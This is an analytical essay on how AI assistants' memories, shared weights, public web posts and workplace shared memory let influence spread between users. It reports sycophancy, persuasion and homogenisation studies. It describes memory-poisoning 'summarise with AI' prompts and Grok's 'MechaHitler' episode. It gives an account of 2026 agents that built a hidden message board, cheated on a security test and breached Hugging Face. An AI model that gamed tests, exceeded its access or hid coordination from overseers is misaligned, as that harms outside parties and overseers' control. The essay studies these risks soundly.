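In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American college students put their everyday questions to the researchers' chatbot for two weeks, about 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without memory profiles drawn from those chats. The profiles raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. When explaining political topics, the models leaned toward a student's views only when they could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini could do so at least roughly for 71% of the students.

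Memory tends to make assistants more agreeable, though how much depends heavily on the model and the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by giving the model only the memories whose wording was close enough to the question. A strict threshold cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%.

An assistant that agrees with everyone leaves each user more confident in what that user already thought. To move users to a different view, it would have to turn what it remembers into better arguments, and the evidence that it can do so is weak. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their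 agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models also received the participant's starting view and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine more facts such as age and party. This information added 0.43 points on average to the shift in agreement, and never more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive, raised the shift from 8.3 points to 10.6.

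Smaller studies have had mixed results on personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. It also cites large studies that found little benefit from targeting. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one earlier study that had explicitly personalised the model's messages.

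These experiments gave the models a paragraph or a few facts about a stranger. A memory store built over a year would hold much more, and might show which arguments had worked on that person before. The small effect in these experiments does not prove that the effect would still be small with that much information.

A long history could also matter because it builds trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, whereas the formula in the previous section had trust start at zero and rise toward a ceiling. Participants answered 30 tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct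 answer after each conversation, an assistant with a helpful record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

In another of their experiments, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Taking advice on a quiz question requires much less trust than letting an assistant pay one's bills, and five conversations are far fewer than a year of use would involve. Still, people seem to trust an assistant a good deal when they first use it, before it has any memory of them.

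### What happened when OpenAI changed the shared weights

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had earlier reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it did not say how many of them talked with the updated model.

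The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, software scores them on several signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If signal $k$ gives answer $y$ the score $r_k(y)$ and has weight $w_k$, the simplest way to combine them is

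$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(y).$$

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the older signals combined and 0.4 on expected user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight $w$ and the older signals $1-w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total score when $w$ exceeds $2/7$, or about 0.29. These scores are invented, but OpenAI's explanation is similar. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Training then makes flattery more common for everyone, including people who have never rated an answer.

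OpenAI released the new version after its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went with the positive results. After two days of monitoring early use and feedback, it concluded on Sunday that the model's behavior was a problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

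Memory was at most a secondary cause. OpenAI reported that a user's memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. The sycophancy came mainly from the shared tendency $b$ in the bank calculation, which OpenAI changed for a very large number of people in about a day.

The episode also comes close to steered influence. OpenAI used ratings, which are results collected across many users, to adjust how the model treated everyone. The goal was users' approval rather than power or a political cause, and nobody at the company wanted flattery. But the company's training data contained the pooled information that step 3 requires, even though each user's memory remained separate.

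OpenAI's quick fix changed the system prompt, which the notation in the first section left out. If $P$ is the system prompt, the model answers user $v$ from $[P \,\|\, M_v \,\|\, q]$, and $P$ can be the same for everyone. A company can change $P$ within hours, without retraining the model or touching anyone's memory. Instances cannot write to $P$ themselves, but the company can use it to influence users, as could an AI that had gained access to the company's systems.

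### How far a conversation moves people

The flattery example shows that a change to a model's weights reaches many users at once. Experiments from 2025 give some idea of how much such a change can shift their opinions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points on average, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The researchers thought the two versions were about the same size and differed in OpenAI's post-training. In a direct comparison the gap was 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 that the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. One company's training decisions can therefore make an assistant considerably more persuasive for all its users.

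The same experiments allow a rough comparison between pooled and personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with many people to train a reward model, a second model that predicted how far each reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for open models that had received only basic training in conversation. For models that companies such as OpenAI had trained heavily, it added 0.6 points, hardly more than the 0.43 from personal information. These gains are small beside the 8 to 12 points that the models got with little more than an instruction.

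This supports the objection to step 3 that models have already learned much of what there is to know about persuasion in training. The evidence is not conclusive, because the issues were familiar and people have already argued about them extensively.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. Across four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, the researchers used ordinary crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. They offered the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers cash prizes of up to £1,000. On political attitudes, AI beat all of them:

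| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with one of the human groups. The advantage seems to come from the volume of argument. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

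AI also raised more money than human canvassers. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had worked for the charity. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved views on immigration more than a short video of a human advocate did, although that comparison reflects the difference in format as much as the use of AI.

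These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. AI's remaining effect on attitudes came from a single conversation, and a consumer assistant can return to a subject many times. These experiments did not measure the effect of regular repetition.

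The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade. An ordinary assistant with a slight lean, answering questions about recipes and tax forms, would have a much smaller effect on any one opinion, but such effects add up, as they did in the bank calculation. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build the models could tilt public arguments by choosing which positions their models argue for.

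### Whether people who share a model grow more alike

Influence can also narrow the range of opinions and styles, even when no particular view gains support. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers judged stories more creative when writers had used story ideas from AI, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

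The effect extends to opinions. In randomised trials, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models make people's writing more alike and can influence the views and judgments they express. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. Suggestions often arrived before they had finished forming their own ideas, so the suggestions set the direction and the writers elaborated on them. The writers did not notice this and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

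None of this needs memory, and it may not even need shared weights. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers from each. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average. If that is right, people who use rival assistants will still get many of the same ideas, and competition between companies provides less variety than one would expect.

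Researchers dispute how much of this similarity is surprising. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study compared answers to one request with answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they found that a different prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their criticism concerns the models' answers, so it does not apply to the experiments in which people wrote with and without AI.

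### Retraining as a slow form of pooling

Companies can train later models on users' chats and can use their ratings as a reward signal, as with GPT-4o. Users also affect which models a company releases. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small group and looks at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they use it. Even if no chats were used in training, this test would favour models that users like and return to, and everybody would then get the model that was selected.

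Retraining is slow compared with updating a memory store. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, or about one every ten weeks. Updates at that rate are too slow for the campaign that needed to know which volunteers were ready today, but fast enough for learning which of two messages persuades more people.

By default, OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from business plans, which partly reverses step 5 of the argument. Conversations from users with separate memories can enter the shared weights, while those from workplace customers, whose shared records are the concern in step 5, don't unless the customers opt in.

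The company decides what training reinforces but may not foresee the effect. OpenAI's account suggests that users' approval pulls a model toward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for this pull in three public collections of human ratings and found it weak. In the collection where it was strongest, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 36% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 25%, and the rest were ties. The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right. It also seems to depend a good deal on who does the rating. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the preference was strong in a collection of votes from an open website and slightly reversed in one that sampled people from five countries.

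Companies also use models to grade other models, which can introduce unintended aims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request did not mention agreement, but the instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of instructions and on an opposite set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite instructions. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they expected trouble, and the gaps for 20 random values went in both directions. The experiment shows how one model's wording can give another model a tendency that nobody requested, which can then reach all of that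 model's users.

It is much harder for a deployed model to use this channel deliberately to pass on something it has learned. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* makes this point about training on human feedback. People decide how strongly to reinforce each answer, and the process has no intended way for an instance to transmit knowledge to later ones. A thumbs-up marks an answer as good but doesn't record what the instance had concluded about its user or why it chose those words. To use ratings as a kind of memory, a model would already have to be training-gaming, which means choosing its behaviour in training for the effect on its later weights. Many instances might also have to coordinate, and even then it is unclear how well a specific conclusion would get through.

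Suppose an instance discovers that customers worried about a bank failure respond to one particular argument. If it uses the argument and the user gives a thumbs-up, training makes similar replies slightly more likely in similar conversations. The discovery spreads only if many instances make it, many users approve, and the company's other training signals do not discourage it. Users rate how much they like an answer, not whether it changed their mind, so a persuasive reply may get no reward.

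Developers could remove this obstacle on purpose. Redwood Research describes online training, in which a company updates the weights every few days on recent code, conversations and events so that the model can recall them without having them in its context. The company could use supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a text rather than only to score well. Later instances could then learn information from the text itself, including whatever earlier instances had written in it. Companies have good reason to do this, because a model that remembers recent work is more useful. If a company trained on many consumers' chats this way, keeping their memory stores separate would do much less to stop information from passing between users.

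### Whether copies of one model share an aim

Much of the worry about separate instances depends on the assumption that they have the same goals. On one view, all copies of a model are effectively a single actor because they have the same weights. Any goals produced by training would be present in every conversation, so the copies would not need to communicate or agree on anything. Each copy could also roughly predict what the others would do by considering what it would do in their place.

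The opposing view is that what an instance pursues depends on its context. The man selling his flat and the woman looking for one may both use the same model. His instance tries to get a high price and hers a low one, because each was trained to help its user. The aim of the instance serving user $u$ is $g_u = G(\theta, c_u)$, where $c_u$ is everything in its context. The instances share $\theta$ and therefore the function $G$, but they share an aim only if $G$ gives the same result whatever the context contains.

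Sycophancy fits the second description. After the April update, GPT-4o flattered people with opposite opinions, and nothing suggests that it was moving them toward one conclusion. In the persuasion experiments, the models argued for whatever position the researchers had assigned, so the aim came from the prompt. This evidence covers behaviour that is easy to observe and does not rule out a hidden goal that stays the same across contexts, because a model with such a goal might well follow instructions for now.

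Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that training often produces a goal of that kind. A model that schemes in every context, secretly pursuing aims its developers would reject, should be hard to catch. But researchers who had trained a model to cheat covertly caught it by questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant, which suggests that such behaviour can depend on context. Redwood Research imagines an AI that usually ignores how its developer treats AI systems but comes to resent that treatment in some conversations.

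There is still a case for treating the copies as one actor when planning safeguards. Redwood Research has worked on AI control, the design of precautions on the assumption that the deployed model is working against its developer. Precautions that hold when every copy is hostile also hold when only a few are. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about the copies' actual goals.

How much separate memory helps depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If aims depend on context, a bad aim that arises in one user's conversations can persist in that user's store but cannot spread to other users through memory. Redwood Research includes several independent memory banks among its suggested precautions against the spread of such aims, and consumer assistants already have something like this for privacy reasons. If training gave every copy the same aim, separate stores only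 limit what the copies can learn from one another's users.

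## Shared records outside the memory feature: web pages, files and people

Siloed memory stops one user's instance from writing to another user's memory store, but content from one user's chat can still reach another user's assistant through a public web page. Suppose the parent from the birthday card example posts ChatGPT's jellyfish design on a forum, and a stranger later asks Gemini for party ideas. If Gemini searches the web and finds the post, the parent's chat has affected the stranger's, even though they used different companies' assistants.

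In the notation of the first section, the post reaches user $v$ as part of the request $q$. An email, a shared document, a code file or something the user pastes in can arrive the same way. The jellyfish will probably spread no further. Influence can build up through such a channel only if the second instance's output ends up somewhere that more instances will read it.

### Grok's replies on X

This happens often on X, where users can ask Grok, xAI's assistant, to join a public conversation. Grok reads the posts and writes a public reply, which another instance of Grok may later read while answering someone else.

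In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for several hours and often called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites this as a case of odd character traits spreading among instances through the internet. On this reading, a few replies used the name, later instances found those replies and took on the same character, and their replies added to the material that further instances could find.

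xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said had made Grok too easily swayed by users' posts, including extremist ones. In both accounts the harmful text reached Grok through X. They differ on how much depended on Grok's own earlier replies. If the update was enough, each instance could have gone wrong separately by reading what people had written, and the episode resembles the week when GPT-4o flattered everybody.

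A simple formula shows what is in dispute. Let $A$ be the number of replies that would have used the name even if no instance had ever read another's output, and let $c$ be the average number of further replies that each such reply causes. If $c$ is below 1, the total is

$$A(1 + c + c^2 + \dots) = \frac{A}{1-c}.$$

With $A = 100$, the total is 125 replies when $c = 0.2$ and 1,000 when $c = 0.9$. A fraction $c$ of all the replies spread from earlier ones. If $c$ is above 1, the number keeps growing until someone intervenes or the channel is saturated. Redwood Research uses the episode as an illustration and does not estimate $c$. The name was also memorable, so many users presumably asked Grok about it, which would have brought it into new conversations whether or not Grok was reading its own replies.

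Neither account describes an instance trying to spread the character. Together, the messages had a large public effect in a few hours, so this was total influence, but Grok gained no new trust or permissions and probably lost some.

Redwood Research is more worried about a goal that a model would try to spread. A model might behave well in every test before release, then start to pursue an ambitious goal of its own during some unusual task. An instance with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others, since success is more likely if more instances work on it. It could leave instructions in a shared codebase, where many instances work on the same files. It might also pass the goal on unintentionally, because models tend to continue patterns of behaviour they find in their context. Redwood Research considered this quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were not reliable enough,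 stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning, but it expected those obstacles to shrink.

Even if an AI's aims depend on its context, separate memory stores would not prevent this kind of spread, because a thousand instances could get the same context by reading the same codebase.

### People who passed on "spiral" texts

In the spring of 2025, some people began filling their Reddit accounts with long texts written by a chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o. According to these texts, the chatbot had awakened as a character with its own name. Their recurring themes were spirals, recursion and consciousness. Many users also posted short prompts, known as seeds, meant to bring out a similar character in other people's chatbots. Others saved longer descriptions of a character so that they could revive it in a new chat or on another company's model.

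People took the place of a shared memory store. A user posted text from one chat on Reddit, a stranger pasted it into another chat, and the second instance read it as part of its request. People who tried the seeds informally found that they sometimes worked, including on models other than GPT-4o. So the seeds could carry a style of talking, and something like a personality, from one user's assistant to another's.

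That doesn't show that copying caused most of the cases. GPT-4o may instead have tended to talk this way with receptive users, who got similar results because they were all using the same weights. Some users were upset to find strangers posting what they had taken for their own discoveries, which suggests they hadn't copied them. Anthropic noticed a similar drift toward mystical subjects when it let two copies of Claude talk to each other. New cases also seem to have become less common after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, although the seeds were still available on Reddit.

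In the formula, these observations suggest a large $A$ and a modest $c$. The evidence is weak because it comes mostly from public posts. Someone who had seen a seed months earlier might sincerely report that their chatbot had awakened by itself, and users who never posted are not counted. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o for some users within days, so its withdrawal was not a clean test.

These texts could have spread without a plan behind them, even though many included a request to pass them on and the declared purpose of some was to get into the training data of future models. Texts with such requests are more likely to be copied, so readers come across them more often. A chain letter can spread this way even years after its author has died. Users also had their own motives. Some believed that the characters were conscious and saw posting as a way to help them, and others seem to have enjoyed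 being among the first to know about something important.

Most of this was total influence, from many separate conversations in which a chatbot encouraged someone's beliefs. The reaction to GPT-4o's withdrawal was closer to accumulated influence. Users who had become attached to the model mourned it in public and campaigned for its return, and OpenAI brought it back. Many presumably just preferred the old model and had no interest in spirals. Still, attachment formed in separate chats turned into pressure on a company, and the instances did not need to share anything because their users could talk to each other. The trust formula in the second section treated each user's trust as a separate stock, but here users combined those stocks themselves.

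### OpenAI's agents and the message board

In July 2026, instances at OpenAI worked together, whereas the cases above can be explained without assuming that. The instances were agents, which work through long tasks on their own by running software. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to work alone. But the sandboxes all used the same internal service for installing software, and the agents found that they could leave messages for one another there.

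According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the practice began during training in May, when an agent left a note asking whether anyone had found a missing file. Its reasoning shows it did not expect this to work. In early July the agents used the service so heavily that it went down, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The agents had a new message board within days of the tests restarting.

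METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the main board by July 13. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data and control over parts of its systems.

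The agents were trying to pass a test called ExploitGym. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and agents stuck on such tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read about the test online and believed that its automatic scorer would also check how they had got each flag, so they set out to fool it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's version did not check how they got the flags, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

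OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two motives are hard to separate. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR found signs that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping the other agents. METR used an AI model for this classification and did not have time to check it closely. The same was true of much of the investigation, which covered over a thousand very long transcripts in six days on site. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

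The agents also readily adopted one another's goals, which OpenAI lists among the causes of the incident. Many that joined the attack recognised that it was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts, but METR found that this very rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

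The board also let work outlast the agent that began it. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger compute budget. The newcomer organised several large projects and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to the newcomer. Other agents ran experiments that might ruin their own chances of passing, so that the rest could learn from the results. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, because some of it may have been a distraction, and by July 13 the agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

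This is what we would expect from a shared record, given steps 2 and 3 of the argument. The agents adjusted a joint effort based on pooled results, and the access one agent gained made the next step easier for the others. But they were influencing computers and each other, not the public. They were also all working for OpenAI, so the board connected separate tasks for one principal and was not pooled state in the strict sense.

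Having the same weights probably helped the agents understand each other. About 95% of them were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, perhaps because the writer and the reader were the same or similar models doing similar tasks.

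An ordinary chatbot has much less opportunity to do any of this. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards, and many of the agents worked for days on problems that had no solution. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect customer data or its products, but by July 19, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Software and permissions also separate users' memories from one another. Redwood Research warns that an instance with enough access inside an AI company could alter memory files and system prompts, and it could then write to $M_v$ for people it had never talked to. Step 1 therefore assumes that the company's security is good enough to keep its own models out.

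### One company, many separate memories

Outsiders can write to the assistant memories of many users without breaking into anything. In February 2026 Microsoft described how companies were doing this through buttons that offer to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contains both the request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant complies, its software saves the instruction, which then looks like one of the user's own preferences in later chats.

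Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance and health. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminals or hackers, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons were available online, advertised as a way for a website to build a presence in AI memory.

These are counts of attempts. Microsoft did not establish how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and it noted that the effect varied between assistants and changed as their makers added protections. Several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. The researchers searched links in email traffic, so they would have missed companies whose buttons appeared only on their websites. Microsoft also sells software that detects such links, which gives it some reason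 to stress the danger, although the intent of the prompts it published is clear.

In the bank example, suppose the first bank gets such an instruction into 50,000 people's memories, and each instruction raises that person's chance of picking the bank by 2 percentage points. The bank gains 1,000 customers on average, as many as it gained from the slight lean in the shared weights across a million users. No instance has passed anything to another, because the same sentence is stored separately in each of the 50,000 memories.

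Here a human firm gains influence through the assistants. It certainly has an aim, and it could also steer by trying different wordings on different pages and keeping whichever brought in the most customers. The record that step 3 requires would then be the firm's own sales data, which no rule about assistants' memories can cover.

Separate memory may make this kind of influence harder to notice. Each user can open only their own store, where a note about a trusted supplier looks unremarkable. The company that runs the assistant could compare the stores and see that thousands of people had apparently developed the same preference in the same words, but the users and their instances cannot.

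### What these channels lack

A designed memory store delivers its contents every time, or nearly so, while a web page may go unread for years. If each instance independently has a 1% chance of finding a given post, the chance that at least one of 100 instances finds it is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Public channels are therefore much better at spreading something useful to any reader, such as a seed or a way to cheat, than at getting a message to one recipient. They would be a poor way for the assistant of the woman who wants a flat to reach the assistant of the man who must sell his.

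Even the agents' board, which had eager readers, was unreliable. METR could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files it identified there, and most of the others were corrupted or incomplete. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One said it would take a risky step unless another agent objected, then allowed about 40 seconds for objections. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically so readers could check who had sent them. METR counted only 429 signed messages, however, and at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

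These channels are also not private. If an instance uses a public page to pass on a user's secret, anyone who looks at the page can see it, including the company. Some of the spiral texts were in code, but part of that code was a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. People therefore have a chance to notice what is happening, though they may not act on it. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but that the people who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool also raised an alarm on June 27. Staff traced the activity to the board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

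A memory product also has software that selects what to keep. On the web, that depends mostly on people's attention, which favours striking or flattering material. This may be why a grotesque name and talk of awakening spread so well, but it would do little to spread a dull but useful fact about which argument persuades bank customers. The agents' board kept almost everything. By the evening of July 9, after one day, the list of messages alone came to 14 megabytes, and agents had trouble finding the ones meant for them.

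The agents dealt with this problem themselves. That evening, one agent set up a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, but no other agent ever used that mailbox. A second agent had the same idea about five hours later, and others copied it. By the end of July 13, METR counted more than 19,000 mailbox messages.

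## What workplace products pool, and who can write to it

The agents in OpenAI's tests had to improvise a shared record on a service meant for installing software, but businesses can now buy AI products that include one. Step 5 of the argument is that workplace products pool state across their users, but only some of them do. People use the phrase "shared memory" for at least four arrangements: common documents that each employee's assistant can search, projects that several employees join, one agent that many employees use, and a memory store that agents serving different people can write to.

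Suppose a sales employee tells her assistant that a large customer will pay a £200,000 bill in January instead of December. A colleague in finance is using an assistant to forecast the company's year-end cash, and without this fact his forecast will be £200,000 too high. Whether his assistant can use it depends on how the product shares memory between users, and often on where she mentioned it.

Counting each employee as a principal makes more sense here than counting only the company, even though both employees work for it. Each gives an assistant their own tasks, and step 5 concerns influence over many people.

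### Memory that stays with one employee

Some workplace products keep each user's memory separate, as consumer products do. ChatGPT Business ties memories to each employee's account, so the finance employee's assistant would get nothing from the sales employee's chats. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* adds that people who merge a personal account into the company's workspace bring their old memories with them. The workspace's owner can switch memory off for everyone, which deletes what ChatGPT has already saved.

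Claude's memory is separate for each user, although Anthropic introduced it in 2025 as memory for teams. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude now uses the same memory in a user's chats and in Cowork, a tool for handing off whole tasks. Administrators of Team and Enterprise plans decide whether employees may use memory, and employees who may use it must turn it on themselves.

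Microsoft's Copilot seems to follow the same pattern. The Executive Brief's *Asana says agent fixes must transfer team-wide* reports that Copilot stores memories about an individual's role, preferred tone and working habits. The article also cites a VentureBeat report that some buyers now require shared memory, because when an agent learns from only one person, everyone else has to correct it again. If so, workplace vendors have a commercial reason to pool memory.

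### Common documents

Employees already share many records, and an assistant can search them without any memory of its own. If the assistant searches with the account of the person asking, it finds only what that person could already open. Asana's *Understanding access control, memories, integrations, and approvals for AI Teammates and Dash* describes this rule for AI Teammates, the agents in Asana's work-management software. When an employee asks one to look in Google Drive, it uses that employee's Drive account.

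The finance employee's assistant can use the payment date if the sales employee or her assistant has put it in a customer record that he can open. If the record is in a folder that only the sales team can open, his assistant cannot find it. The assistant does not change who may read what, but because it searches thousands of files in seconds, it will find facts that he would never have looked for.

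Documents become pooled state when assistants write to them as well as read them. One user's assistant could record in a shared file which sales pitch worked, and a colleague's assistant could use that note the next day. By default, OpenAI's agents for businesses ask a person for approval before they write to a connected app, so someone would normally have a chance to see such a note before it was saved.

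OpenAI also sells Frontier, a platform for running a company's agents. It gives all those agents a shared "semantic layer" that describes the company's information and decisions. This would help the finance employee's agent interpret payment dates and locate the system that holds them. The layer would include this particular date only if a person or an agent had entered it in a system the layer covers.

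### Shared projects

A shared ChatGPT project would pass the date on to the finance employee if he and his colleague were both members. According to OpenAI, he could also open the project and read his colleague's chat. If only the sales team belonged to the project, the date would stay inside it.

OpenAI lets project owners give some members chat access without edit access. These members can still contribute to the project's memory by talking to ChatGPT, so more people can affect the memory than can change the project's instructions. On business plans an owner can invite a whole workgroup at once, and the company may restrict invitations to its own staff. According to OpenAI Academy, Enterprise administrators can switch shared projects on or off for everyone or for particular groups.

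In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Business Shared Projects should support Work Mode*, the owner of a small company complains that sharing a project disables some of ChatGPT's other features. That may discourage people from putting a whole company's work in one project. Google's shared notebooks are similar to ChatGPT's shared projects.

### One agent used by many people

In April 2026 OpenAI launched workspace agents, which a team can set up once and use together in ChatGPT or in Slack, a workplace messaging app. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says the agents "get better as teams use them", which seems to mean that what an agent learns from one employee will help the next.

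According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), an agent has a separate memory for each user when people run it in ChatGPT, and a separate memory for each channel when they run it in Slack. Nothing passes between the ChatGPT memories and the Slack ones. If the sales employee tells the agent about the late payment in ChatGPT, it won't remember the payment when her colleague uses it. If she tells it in a Slack channel that he also uses, the agent can use the fact when it answers him there. It can't draw on that memory in a different channel.

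People can still improve the agent for everyone by editing it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, an agent's owner can let colleagues or whole groups edit its instructions and attached files (up to 10 gigabytes in total) and publish a new version. The sales employee could add the payment date to one of those files, making it available to everyone who uses the agent. Builders can see how many people use the agent and how often, but they can't tell from those counts alone whether it persuaded them of anything.

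Many colleagues can contribute to the memory of Asana's AI Teammates, with a filter on who benefits. *How AI Teammates Build Memory* (2026) explains that a Teammate can save a lesson during or after a task and attach it to the relevant task, project or document. When someone starts a new task, the software gives the Teammate the memories that seem relevant, then adds others as the Teammate opens projects. Asana gives the example of a report that comes out in an unexpected format because a different colleague stated a preference the week before.

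A Teammate can use a memory only if the person who started the current run is allowed to see the work the memory came from. Suppose the sales employee mentions the late payment in a comment on a task called "Collect the Q4 invoice". If the finance employee can open that task, the Teammate can use the memory in his forecast. Otherwise it can't, even though both employees use the same Teammate. If someone removes the Teammate from the task, it loses the memory.

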